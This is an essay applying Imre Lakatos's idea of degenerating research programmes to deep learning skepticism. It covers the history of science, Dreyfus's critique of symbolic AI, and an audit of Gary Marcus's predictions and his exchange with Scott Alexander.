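# Was Deep Learning Skepticism a Degenerating Research Programme?

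## What is a degenerating research programme?

Deep learning skepticism is the view that deep learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence, will fall short of some stated ability or use. Prominent scientists and philosophers have argued for versions of it since about 2010, and many named specific things they said the technology could not do. Later systems did many of those things. Supporters of deep learning accuse the skeptics of moving the goalposts by saying that a task requires real intelligence, then denying it once a machine has done the task. The skeptics make the same accusation against the supporters, complaining that the promised breakthrough is always a few years away and that enthusiasts announce it based on tests that measure something narrower.

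Both accusations concern what people do with a claim after it has failed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), who taught at the London School of Economics, devised a test for when scientists may reasonably keep a theory that has made a false prediction. He had physics and mathematics in mind.

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on data. A neural network is a large mathematical function. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, applies a simple further operation and passes the results to the next layer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Programmers choose the data and the network's layout, but they do not write rules for the task itself.

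A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and it produces text by adding one at a time. A reasoning model is an LLM that has also learned, through reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts.

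Scaling means improving models by increasing computation, data and network size. Much of the dispute is about how much scaling can achieve. Its supporters expect larger models to acquire abilities that smaller ones lack, while many skeptics think the models are missing some ingredient that scaling won't supply.

### Where the blame falls

Lakatos started from Karl Popper, his senior colleague in London, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. On a strict reading of Popper, honest scientists name that observation in advance and drop the theory if it turns up. Working scientists don't do this. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a BBC radio talk, Lakatos (1973) pointed out that Newton's theory of gravitation could not explain the moon's motion when Newton published it. Copernicus's system implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly against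 the more distant ones over a year, as the earth circles the sun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), nobody detected this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus's book and long after astronomers had accepted his system.

There is a logical reason why they could. A theory on its own rarely implies anything observable. Newton's laws yield a position for a planet only when an astronomer adds the masses and positions of the other bodies, a theory of how the telescope works, and the assumption that nothing else is pulling on the planet. Let H be the theory and A all these additions. A failed prediction then supports this argument:

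1. If H and A are both true, observation O will occur.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore H and A are not both true.

The argument is valid, but it leaves open whether the error lies in H or somewhere in A. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (Duerr and Wolf, 2023) describes a current example. The outer parts of galaxies rotate faster than the gravity of their visible matter allows. Most physicists keep the accepted law of gravity and add unseen "dark" matter, which would make up about 85 per cent of all matter. A minority change the law instead. Neither logic nor any fixed rule settles who is right, and Duerr and Wolf note that the error could also lie in the accuracy or interpretation of the data. The same problem arises in tests of AI. When a model fails a reasoning test, the fault may lie in the model or in the wording of the questions. When it passes, it may have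 reasoned, or the answers may have been in its training data.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, proposed judging research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, the central claims that adherents do not give up when a prediction fails. For Newtonians, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Adherents absorb the failure by changing the auxiliary assumptions that form a protective belt around the hard core.

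A programme also has a positive heuristic, which guides what scientists build, test or modify next. Newton, for example, began with one point-like planet going round a fixed point-like sun. His own third law ruled this out, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve around a common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, gave the bodies size, set them spinning and finally let the planets pull on one another. He made most of these changes to fix problems within the theory, before he looked hard at the data. He must have known his first versions were false, and he knew roughly what would replace them.

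### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed noticeably from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each supposed that an unknown planet further out was disturbing its orbit, and each calculated that planet's position from the disturbance. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed the Berlin observatory's telescope at the position Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune within one degree of it.

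Mercury's orbit also didn't match predictions. The point where it comes closest to the sun creeps forward over time, and in 1859 Le Verrier showed that it moves faster than the pull of the known planets can explain. The excess is only about 43 arcseconds a century by later measurements. He tried the solution that had worked before and proposed a planet, or a swarm of small bodies, between Mercury and the sun. An amateur astronomer reported seeing such a planet cross the sun's face, and it was soon named Vulcan. Observers searched for it for decades, especially during total eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained this excess without an extra planet.

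The two rescues came from the same man, protected the same hard core and altered the same part of the protective belt. They differ in the kinds of progress they made, of which Lakatos distinguished two. A series of theories is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts something that its predecessor did not. It is empirically progressive if some of those additional predictions come true. A programme is progressive when it meets both conditions and degenerating when it does not. The Neptune hypothesis met both, but the Vulcan hypothesis met only the first, because it predicted the location of a body that nobody had otherwise expected and astronomers never found it.

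Vulcan was respectable science when Le Verrier proposed it, but how an astronomer responds after the search finds nothing matters more. A principled revision admits the failure and makes a new claim that could also fail. For example, the astronomer might say that Vulcan is too small for present telescopes and work out which instrument would reveal it. An ad hoc revision rescues the claim without adding anything testable, as when the astronomer says only that Vulcan must be hidden somehow.

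Lakatos used to tell his students a longer version, in which a Newtonian blames a cloud of cosmic dust when a predicted planet can't be found, then blames a mistake in the theory behind a satellite's instruments when the cloud can't be found either. He meant the story seriously, because each excuse gave scientists something new to look for, and that was enough for theoretical progress. He thought empirical success only had to come intermittently. This lenient standard allows a programme a long run of disappointments as long as some of its predictions eventually come true.

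Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. In his account, Marxists boldly predicted that the working class would sink into absolute poverty and that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised society. Both predictions failed. Marxists explained each failure only after the event, for instance by adding a theory of imperialism to account for rising wages, and their explanations led to no new predictions that came true.

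The Newtonian programme survived the failure to find Vulcan because it was succeeding almost everywhere else and had no better rival until Einstein. Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep it. He held that a failed prediction is never enough reason to discard a theory unless scientists also have one that explains more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether he applied this rule to every degenerating programme, because he seems to have thought that people could reasonably abandon Marxism without a replacement.

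Some Newtonians were willing to change the hard core. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall noted that the theory would match Mercury's orbit if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. The philosopher Alan Musgrave used proposals like this against Lakatos's claim that scientists protect a hard core simply by deciding to. Discussing these proposals in *Imre Lakatos*, Allan (2016) suggests a better reason why scientists kept the inverse-square law. It had a geometrical explanation, since an influence that spreads out evenly from a point weakens with the square of the distance, and an exponent like Hall's would have lost that explanation. If Allan is right, people who cling to a central claim may be protecting its explanatory power, so stubbornness alone is weak evidence of bad faith.

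### Which predictions count as novel

Everything in this test depends on the word "novel". A theory of gravity earns no credit when a dropped stone falls, however often it happens. Lakatos at first counted a prediction as novel only if no rival theory made it and nobody already knew the fact. One of his favourite cases was Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to work out that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758. It did, after both men had died. The rival views of the time offered nothing comparable: Kepler had thought that comets travel in straight lines, and popular opinion took them for divine warnings. (Lakatos has Halley calculating the return "to the minute", which improves the story.)

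Mercury's orbit exposed a flaw in this definition. Astronomers had known about the planet's excess motion for decades before 1915, so by Lakatos's original criterion, explaining it did not count in favour of Einstein's theory. Yet physicists regarded the explanation as one of the best reasons to accept the theory. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed that a known fact should also count as novel if no rival predicts it and the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it. Lakatos accepted this amendment in a paper they wrote together. Einstein had built general relativity to solve other problems, and its explanation of Mercury's orbit was a by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the amendment looks a little ad hoc but considers it an improvement.

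It therefore matters when a prediction about AI was made and how the person making it arrived at it. Suppose a critic sees a model fail at long multiplication, then claims that such models cannot multiply. The claim fits the failure because the critic made it to fit. But if the critic's explanation of the failure also implies failure on a quite different task where supporters of scaling expect success, the result on that task is real evidence. The same standard applies to an enthusiast who forecasts next year's score by extending a well-known trend.

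### Redefining the terms

A claim can also survive a counterexample if its defender changes what the words mean. Lakatos called this monster-barring and illustrated it in *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary classroom dialogue first published in 1963–64. The class is discussing the conjecture that for any polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is two, or V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

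A pupil then produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. Counting both the inner and outer surfaces, it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F is 4 instead of 2. Another pupil says the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, and offers a new definition that excludes it. When someone joins two tetrahedra along a single edge, which gives 3, he tightens the definition again. He can go on like this indefinitely and never be wrong, but the conjecture covers fewer solids each time, and in the end it would be true only by definition.

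A better response is to accept the counterexample and find which step of the proof it breaks. For a solid with a tunnel through it, like a picture frame, this leads to a restricted conjecture about "normal" polyhedra, those without holes or tunnels. Here the mathematician has admitted that the original claim was false and has learned why. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the restriction also excludes some solids that obey the formula, such as a cube with a square hole drilled through it (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). Mathematicians eventually found a more general rule. If no face has a hole in it, a solid with g tunnels satisfies V − E + F = 2 − 2g, so shapes that had been counterexamples became cases the theory predicts.

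Changing a definition is sometimes a legitimate way to defend a theory. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5 times hydrogen's. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving methods of purification, but the measured weight stayed near 35.5. Lakatos recounts that the solution required a new concept of a pure element. Ernest Rutherford's school realised that two substances can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still be separable by physical means. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two such forms, now called isotopes, with weights close to 35 and 37. As in monster-barring, the awkward sample no longer counted as pure, but the new definition also implied that experimenters should be able to separate the two forms, and they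 could have failed.

The same question applies when a model passes a test of "understanding" or "reasoning" and someone then decides that the word meant something else. The claim has changed but still has content if the new meaning comes with a test that models might pass or fail, whereas it has lost content if the new meaning only disqualifies the result.

### Programmes that predict nothing

Some objections to AI are philosophical and make no predictions about what we will observe, so failed predictions cannot count against them. For example, a critic may grant that a machine can produce every sentence a person would and still deny that it understands any of them.

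Lakatos had a separate notion for such cases, which seems to be the older of the two. He developed it against Rudolf Carnap, a leading philosopher of science who had tried to build an inductive logic, a formal system for calculating how strongly evidence supports a theory. Most philosophers thought Carnap had beaten Popper in their long debate, since Carnap's work was careful and Popper's attempts to refute it had failed. Lakatos accepted this but still judged Carnap's programme a failure. Each of Carnap's problems had led to sub-problems, and his solutions to some of these had raised more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos complained that Carnap set out to explain how facts can support scientific theories and ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

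Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift. Drifting away from the original problem is harmless if the new one is more interesting or important. The shift is degenerating when the new problems matter less, and in the extreme case people work only on puzzles they created along the way. This standard is much more subjective than the one for empirical programmes, where anyone can check whether a planet is where the theory predicted. The relative importance of philosophical problems is a matter of judgement, and Carnap's admirers disagreed with Lakatos about it.

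Even for empirical programmes, the verdict is a matter of degree and can change, because a degenerating programme may recover. One programme in IQ research that Lakatos's circle had condemned made a striking comeback within about thirteen years. Lakatos saw nothing dishonest in staying with a degenerating programme and trying to turn it round, provided that its adherents kept the record of its failures public. Paul Feyerabend objected that this standard forbids nothing and so is hardly a standard.

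Applying the test to an ongoing dispute also requires knowing what the hard core is. Lakatos conceded that historians can identify it only with hindsight, and Allan adds that without clear rules they can pick whichever statements suit the verdict they want. The hard core of deep learning skepticism is harder to identify than Newton's, because Newton set out his laws in a single book, while the critics of deep learning wrote separately, over many years and from several disciplines.

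## Do the skeptics share a research programme?

The critics of deep learning do not share a hard core. They agree that current methods will fall short, but they give at least six different reasons, some of which conflict. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, applies the wider label "AI skeptic" also to writers who object to machine-made art and to teachers who worry that students will let chatbots do their thinking. Those teachers worry because the technology works, so its successes are not evidence against their view.

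### Six central claims

The oldest claim, from cognitive science, is that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much like those in a computer program. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and his colleague Zenon Pylyshyn defended it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued from what they called systematicity, meaning that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. This is easy to explain if thoughts are made of symbols, because both thoughts contain the same parts in a different order. A neural network need not contain such parts, so it could in principle learn one thought without the other.

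Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might carry out symbolic operations at a lower level, as transistors do in a computer. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, sets out the resulting dilemma. A network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing symbols is no alternative to the symbolic theory. This is a fair challenge to a theory of human thought, but it works badly as a forecast about machines, because a critic can respond to any success by saying that the network must have implemented symbols. That response can be tested only if researchers can look inside the network and check.

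The psychologist Gary Marcus put the idea in a more testable form in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. The book's central claim, as he recalled in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), was that the mind needs operations over variables, like the x and y of algebra. The rule y = x + 2 applies to any number, including numbers the learner has never met, whereas the networks Marcus examined needed large samples even to approximate such a rule. He therefore had grounds to expect failures on inputs unlike the training data. His positive heuristic is to build hybrids in which networks handle perception and symbols handle abstract reasoning.

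Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, starts from cause and effect. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he argued that a system which only fits statistical patterns cannot work out what would happen if someone intervened. For example, a storm is more likely when a barometer reads low, so P(storm | low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather, so P(storm | do(low reading)), where "do" marks an action, is no higher than usual. Past records of readings and storms determine the first probability but not the second, since the same records could have come from a world in which barometers cause storms.

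The mathematics is sound, but applying it to LLMs requires assuming that they learn only from passive observation. Text contains many reports of experiments and statements about causes, and a model that can use tools can run its own experiments. Pearl's positive heuristic is well developed. He and others worked out causal diagrams and rules for calculating the effects of actions from them, and he wants learning machines to use causal models.

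In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, and text contains only the words. Their argument is mainly a criticism of existing work. It implies that language should be connected to perception or interaction but offers little guidance on how, and it doesn't cover models that also train on images.

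Yann LeCun helped to develop modern deep learning, and he objects to LLMs, not to neural networks. He thinks intelligence depends on an internal model that predicts how the physical world will change, and that learning to predict words does not produce one. He has proposed a detailed alternative in which networks learn from video by predicting an abstract description of what comes next instead of every pixel.

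In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, a program that needed millions of games to master chess may be highly skilled but not very intelligent. No experiment can refute a definition, but Chollet also published a test called ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. His positive heuristic is to use neural networks to guide a search for short programs that reproduce the examples.

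The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more concerned with deployment. They hold that a new technology spreads slowly however capable it is, because organisations must change how they work and deal with rare but serious failures. A model that passed every test of reasoning would not refute this view. Forecasters and policymakers can use it to work out where to look for delays, though it is less useful for building a better model.

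Duerr and Wolf doubt that the physics theories which change the law of gravity instead of adding dark matter form one programme, because they share little beyond some general aims and a formula that each must reproduce as a limiting case. The critics of deep learning have even less in common. In 2015 LeCun and two colleagues called for new methods to replace rule-based symbol manipulation, which Marcus wants to keep. If one of LeCun's networks learned to plan and reason without symbolic machinery, that would support LeCun's view and count against Marcus's.

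A failed prediction therefore counts only against the claim that led to it, so proving one skeptic wrong is weak evidence against another who gave a different reason. Deep learning researchers have some excuse for forgetting this. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that many of them spent years being told what neural networks could not do and then proved the skeptics wrong.

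### Forty limitations, five open questions

In 2019 and early 2020, 25 experts gave interviews about what might stop deep learning from matching average adults at the mental skills needed for economically relevant work. Most worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists. All 25 considered deep learning useful, but together they named 40 limitations, ranging from adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them) to a lack of conscious perception.

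The total of 40 means little by itself, since many items overlapped and the sample was not meant to be representative. The interviews are more informative about why experts disagreed. Five open questions lay behind much of it:

- Do neural networks form abstract concepts effectively?
- Does their ability to generalise justify optimism?
- Can deep learning build compact causal models of the world, and does it need to?
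- Will planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
- Must a system learn by intervening in a real environment?

Marcus's and Pearl's concerns are easy to recognise here. Nobody's position on deployment would change with the answers.

Optimists and pessimists often drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. Optimists were impressed by how well networks handled unseen test data, while pessimists listed generalisation among the abilities networks lacked. Optimists thought that reasoning and planning might emerge from scaling, and one suggested that incremental steps such as training on code from GitHub could lead to superintelligence. Pessimists thought essential insights were missing and that each new ability would require disproportionate amounts of data. One called the belief in continued progress "blind faith unsupported by facts". The experts gave these views before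 OpenAI released GPT-3, the LLM that made scaling famous, in mid-2020, so they were not explaining its results in hindsight.

Some of the disagreement may have been only about words. The experts seemed to use terms such as "abstraction" in different senses, and they did not agree on what counts as deep learning. To remedy this, the interviewer suggested that pessimists set tasks that would make them more optimistic if a machine succeeded, and that optimists attempt those tasks with deep learning. The pessimists would then have to say in advance what their claims rule out.

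### Does a critic owe a rival theory?

A skeptic can be right about deep learning without having a research programme, just as an engineer can show that a bridge will collapse without designing a better one. In the Nautilus essay, Marcus complained that LeCun had denied him the right to criticise because he did not develop algorithms, and replied that "science needs its critics". Marcus is right about this, because whether a network can do a task does not depend on the qualifications of the person who doubts it.

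The demand for a rival theory can also protect a weak programme, because the lack of a rival does not make a theory true. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who pioneered symbolic AI in the 1950s, wrote that the main evidence for their theory of intelligence was the absence of specific competing hypotheses. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "what else could it be" defence. At first, he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, could reply only with a vague suggestion about holograms in the brain, which Hubert later admitted was unconvincing.

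But Lakatos's test applies to a series of claims. If a critic predicts that networks will fail at one task, sees them succeed, and then predicts failure at another for the same reason, that reason has become a theory of what networks lack. The critic still doesn't have to build a working machine, but does have to say what the theory rules out. Otherwise, new models' mistakes will always seem to confirm the theory, whatever the models learn to do.

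*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) applies Lakatos's scheme to neuroscientists who use neural networks as models of the brain. In their account, the hard core is the idea that such networks are a good language for stating theories of how the brain computes. The protective belt contains the choices of network architecture, training data, objective and learning rule. Adversarial examples fool networks in ways they do not fool people. A strict follower of Popper would conclude that networks are false models of human vision. Doerig and colleagues instead infer that the networks lack some mechanism that makes human vision robust, and that future models should include it.

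They judge the programme "highly progressive", but they work in it themselves. A modelling language is also hard to refute, because researchers can use it to state almost any theory. Their verdict is about how well networks help to explain brains, and it leaves open how far scaling will take LLMs. Still, skeptics can use failures in the same way. If Marcus is right about why networks make a certain kind of mistake, adding symbols should remove it, and researchers can test this by building the hybrid.

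### When the charge was aimed at symbolic AI

A skeptic used Lakatos's phrase against AI three decades ago. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, called symbolic AI "a paradigm case of what philosophers of science call a degenerating research program". His target was the attempt to produce intelligence from facts and rules, which the philosopher John Haugeland had named Good Old-Fashioned AI. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* reviewed the book under the title *Is artificial intelligence a degenerating program?* (1996).

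Dreyfus attributed his definition of a degenerating programme to Lakatos but changed it. In his version, the programme begins with impressive results in a limited domain, meets problems that resist its techniques, stagnates, and loses its researchers once a progressive alternative appears. He left out the requirement of novel predictions, which makes degeneration look like a loss of momentum that may only reflect fashion or funding. He conceded that readers could dismiss his charge as a report of "a transient sociological phenomenon" unless he could show that the most ambitious remaining project was doomed.

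That project was Cyc, in which Douglas Lenat's team was writing down millions of everyday facts for a computer. Lenat gave it a 60 per cent chance of success. Dreyfus replied that much of common sense is know-how that people do not store as facts, such as knowing when a gift would be an insult. He also pointed out that a program takes longer to find the relevant facts the more facts it has to search, whereas people who know more about a situation find it easier to recall what matters. The second argument gave his charge some testable content, because it implied that Cyc would run into trouble as it grew.

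The history of neural networks shows why losing researchers is a poor sign of degeneration. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that single-layer networks needed an impractically large number of components for some simple tasks, such as telling whether a picture contains an odd or even number of dots. They also gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending the approach to more layers would be sterile. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988) write in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that almost everyone in AI considered the matter settled, and that by 1970 only a few poorly funded projects remained. The theorems were correct but did not apply to networks with more layers, which returned in the 1980s and eventually became deep learning.

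Dreyfus welcomed the return of neural networks and wrote that it had "completed the degeneration" of symbolic AI, but he suspected that the revived approach was "getting its deserved chance to fail". A network can group objects by countless similarities, and he thought it would not pick the ones people care about unless it had something like human needs and bodily experience.

Skepticism is hard to treat as one tradition. Fodor and Pylyshyn placed the Dreyfus brothers in the "fan club" of neural networks, while Dreyfus argued that Fodor wrongly assumed everyday understanding rests on a system of implicit beliefs. Marcus places *The Algebraic Mind* in the tradition of Newell and Simon, so he criticises deep learning from within the tradition that Dreyfus had called degenerating.

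### What Dreyfus said about chess

Dreyfus seems never to have made the prediction he is best known for. A few weeks before Dreyfus died in 2017, the philosopher Daniel Dennett told the BBC that Dreyfus had said computers would never play good chess. A 1997 press report claimed he had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traced this story to a report Dreyfus wrote in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In it, he mentioned that one program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and later writers turned this into a prediction about all computers.

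An earlier report of Dreyfus's view was ambiguous. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *The New Yorker* quoted this in 1966 and added that, according to Dreyfus, computers "can't, and won't". Dreyfus was right if he meant within the ten years but wrong if he meant ever, because IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

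The day after Kasparov's defeat, Dreyfus told a television audience that he had said from the beginning that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. His 1965 report implies this, since he wrote that a computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules. But in a table in the same report, he listed chess among the "uncomputable games".

Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasoning as an argument by elimination:

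1. In practice, a computer can master chess only by examining every possible continuation, by using a mathematical shortcut, or by using rules of thumb to discard unpromising moves.
2. Examining every continuation is impossible, since there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games.
3. No shortcut exists like the one for nim, a simple matchstick game that a computer can win by arithmetic.
4. Rules of thumb will not be good enough, because expert players cannot put their judgement into rules.
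5. Therefore computers cannot master chess in practice.

Deep Blue used search and rules of thumb, but it also stored 700,000 grandmaster games and favoured moves that had worked for those players. This let it use the experts' judgement without anyone having to state it as a rule. Dreyfus may have been right about how experts think, but his list of methods was incomplete. Readers can identify that failed premise from his actual argument, but not from the slogan that computers will never play good chess.

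### Rules for the audit

A fair audit of the skeptics' predictions has to establish six things about each one. The same rules apply to bullish forecasts.

- **Wording and date.** The words should come from the critic's own text, since opponents and journalists tend to drop qualifications. The date shows whether the result was already known.
- **Scope.** A claim may concern today's model, LLMs in general or all neural networks. A failure by one model cannot establish a limit on all of them, as the response to Minsky and Papert's proof illustrates.
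- **Deadline.** "Not within ten years" can turn out true or false on a known date. "Never" can be refuted but not confirmed by waiting, and "not soon" is too vague to score unless the critic says how long that is.
- **Outcome.** What did the system do, and under what conditions? It matters whether the answers were in its training data and whether it had outside tools, if the original claim was about a network working alone.
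- **Revision.** After a failure, the critic may admit the error, change an auxiliary assumption, redefine a term or say nothing. Only a change in the critic's own position counts, so one skeptic's new claim cannot rescue another's old one.
- **New prediction.** A revision earns credit if it makes a novel prediction, which here means a result that supporters of scaling would not expect.

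## What did Gary Marcus predict, and how did he revise it?

Since 2012, Gary Marcus has argued that deep learning is useful but that general intelligence will also need other methods, above all symbol manipulation. Nobody has refuted this central claim, because it has no deadline and no machine yet has the general intelligence he means. He has also made dozens of narrower claims about what neural networks cannot do. Several of the boldest were wrong, and his responses range from a reply that almost nothing could refute to a bet with a deadline and money at stake.

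Marcus had already criticised simpler neural networks in papers from 1998 and in *The Algebraic Mind*. He extended the criticism to deep learning in *The New Yorker* in 2012, the year the method became prominent. *Deep Learning* (2018), a longer critique, quoted the article's main points. In the article, he had called deep learning "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He wrote that networks had no way to represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, would probably struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling", and had no obvious means of logical inference. Today's LLMs explain symptoms, work out family relationships and draw simple inferences in ordinary conversation. His wording allowed for this, since he wrote that difficulties were likely and that there was a long way to go, and never said that such abilities were impossible.

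### The ten limits of 2018

The theory behind most of Marcus's predictions comes from an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to return whatever number he gave them, using only even numbers written in binary, with one input for each digit. The networks then copied even numbers correctly, including some they had not seen before, but when he gave them 15 they returned 14. The last binary digit of every even number is 0, so the networks never learned to switch on their last output. A person would have guessed the rule "copy the input" and applied it to odd numbers too.

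Marcus concluded that neural networks interpolate between their training examples but do not extrapolate beyond them. In 2018 he listed ten limits of deep learning and attributed many of them to this fault. Nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they describe the systems of that year, and later successes do not refute them.

| Limit in 2018 | Late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | Partly passed | A model can use a new word after a one-sentence definition, but its training still takes trillions of words. |
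| Learns superficially and transfers poorly | Partly passed | One model can handle contracts, code and poetry. How far skill in mathematics carries over to other work is in dispute. |
| Has no natural way to handle nested structure | Passed | LLMs interpret nested sentences and write working programs. |
| Struggles with inferences that a text leaves unstated | Passed | LLMs can tell who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave" and combine facts from several passages. |
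| Is not transparent | Standing | Researchers can identify some of what happens inside a model, but they usually cannot explain a particular answer. |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Passed | Models pick up background knowledge from text and can apply a formula that the user supplies. |
| Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | Partly passed | LLMs explain familiar causes well. Finding unfamiliar ones from data alone is still hard. |
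| Presumes a stable world | Standing | Web search gives a model recent facts but does not tell it how markets or politics will change. |
| Gives answers that cannot be fully trusted | Standing | Models still state falsehoods with confidence. |
| Is difficult to engineer with | Partly passed | Companies build popular products on LLMs but cannot guarantee how they will behave on unfamiliar inputs. |

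The limits that networks have overcome mostly concerned what they could do, and the remaining ones are mostly about whether people can rely on them or understand them. Marcus might still deny that networks represent sentence structure internally, but his evidence in 2018 was that they made certain errors, which models now seldom make.

In two places Marcus went beyond saying what deep learning had failed to do "thus far". He listed questions that need only common sense, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He wrote that deep learning had "little to offer such problems" and took them as a sign that reaching human flexibility would require entirely different tools alongside it. This is probably his clearest mistake, because LLMs now answer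 such questions easily and learned to do so from text, without a symbolic reasoning module.

The other passage concerned a training method that LeCun favoured, in which a network learns from unlabelled video by predicting the next frame. Marcus saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". LLMs learn on the same principle, by predicting the next word. He was wrong about inference but right about interpretability and debugging.

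He also set four challenges that he thought would push the field beyond pattern recognition. A machine would have to answer open-ended questions about any video or text, pass an eighth-grade science exam, apply what it learned in one video game to another, and build things like tents and IKEA shelves from instructions. These were goals, and he did not predict that machines would fail at any of them. The following year, the Allen Institute for AI's system, which relied heavily on language models, scored above 90 per cent on the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam. Marcus included a harder version of the comprehension challenge in his 2024 bet.

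### The argument with Scott Alexander

In January 2020 Marcus published an essay, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, about the LLM that OpenAI had released the year before. He tested it by giving it the beginnings of short stories to continue. In one, six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 gave the number of frogs as 17. In another, someone had taken clothes to the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2 gave their location as "my mom's house".

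Marcus took such errors as evidence against the philosopher John Locke's view that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns everything from experience. He called GPT-2 a monumental experiment in that idea and wrote that "so far it has failed". GPT-3 came out a few months later with about a hundred times as many adjustable numbers, and it got many of the same questions right.

In 2022, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander predicted that many of the flaws in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would soon disappear in its next versions. He cited Marcus's lists of GPT errors as precedent, because later models no longer made most of them. Marcus replied that the models had indeed become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he saw no reason to think that anyone had solved the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". Larger models had more data about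 how people string words together, but in his view they still did not comprehend anything.

Marcus also offered a bet. If OpenAI gave him and his colleague Ernest Davis access to GPT-4, and it was basically the same design with more data, the two of them would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander, writing on his blog Astral Codex Ten, declined because he expected the same. Since both sides expected this result, it could not favour either of them, so the offer fails Lakatos's condition for a novel prediction.

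Finding more errors cannot settle whether Marcus's reply is right, because people make errors too. Alexander gave a five-year-old the questions Marcus had asked GPT. She got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3, and Alexander asked whether she had a model of the world. One child is a very small sample, but his question is a good one, because if an occasional absurd mistake shows that a system has no model of the world, then small children and tired adults have none either.

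Marcus could have made his claim testable in at least three ways:

- He could have named a type of question on which the error rate would stay the same however large the models became. Alexander complained that he had not.
- He could have set a standard of comparison, such as the error rate of ordinary adults on fresh questions, and agreed to give up the claim if a model did better.
- He could have said what researchers should fail to find inside a network that has no model of the world, and let them look.

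Without something of this kind, "lack of a world model" is just a name for whatever causes the next mistake. Alexander did make specific forecasts. He gave a 66 per cent chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and suggested testing this by whether it could outperform a ten-year-old. He also made a forecast that could count against either him or Marcus, giving a 66 per cent chance that the first generally recognised AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human ability) would descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning without anyone deliberately adding the neurosymbolic systems Marcus recommends.

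Alexander's positive case was weaker than his criticism. He compared GPT-2, with about a billion adjustable numbers, and GPT-3, with about 100 billion, to a brain with perhaps 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible. The comparison explains why failures in small models are poor evidence about large ones, but it doesn't show that large ones will succeed. He also gave his theory of the brain close to a 50-50 chance of being right.

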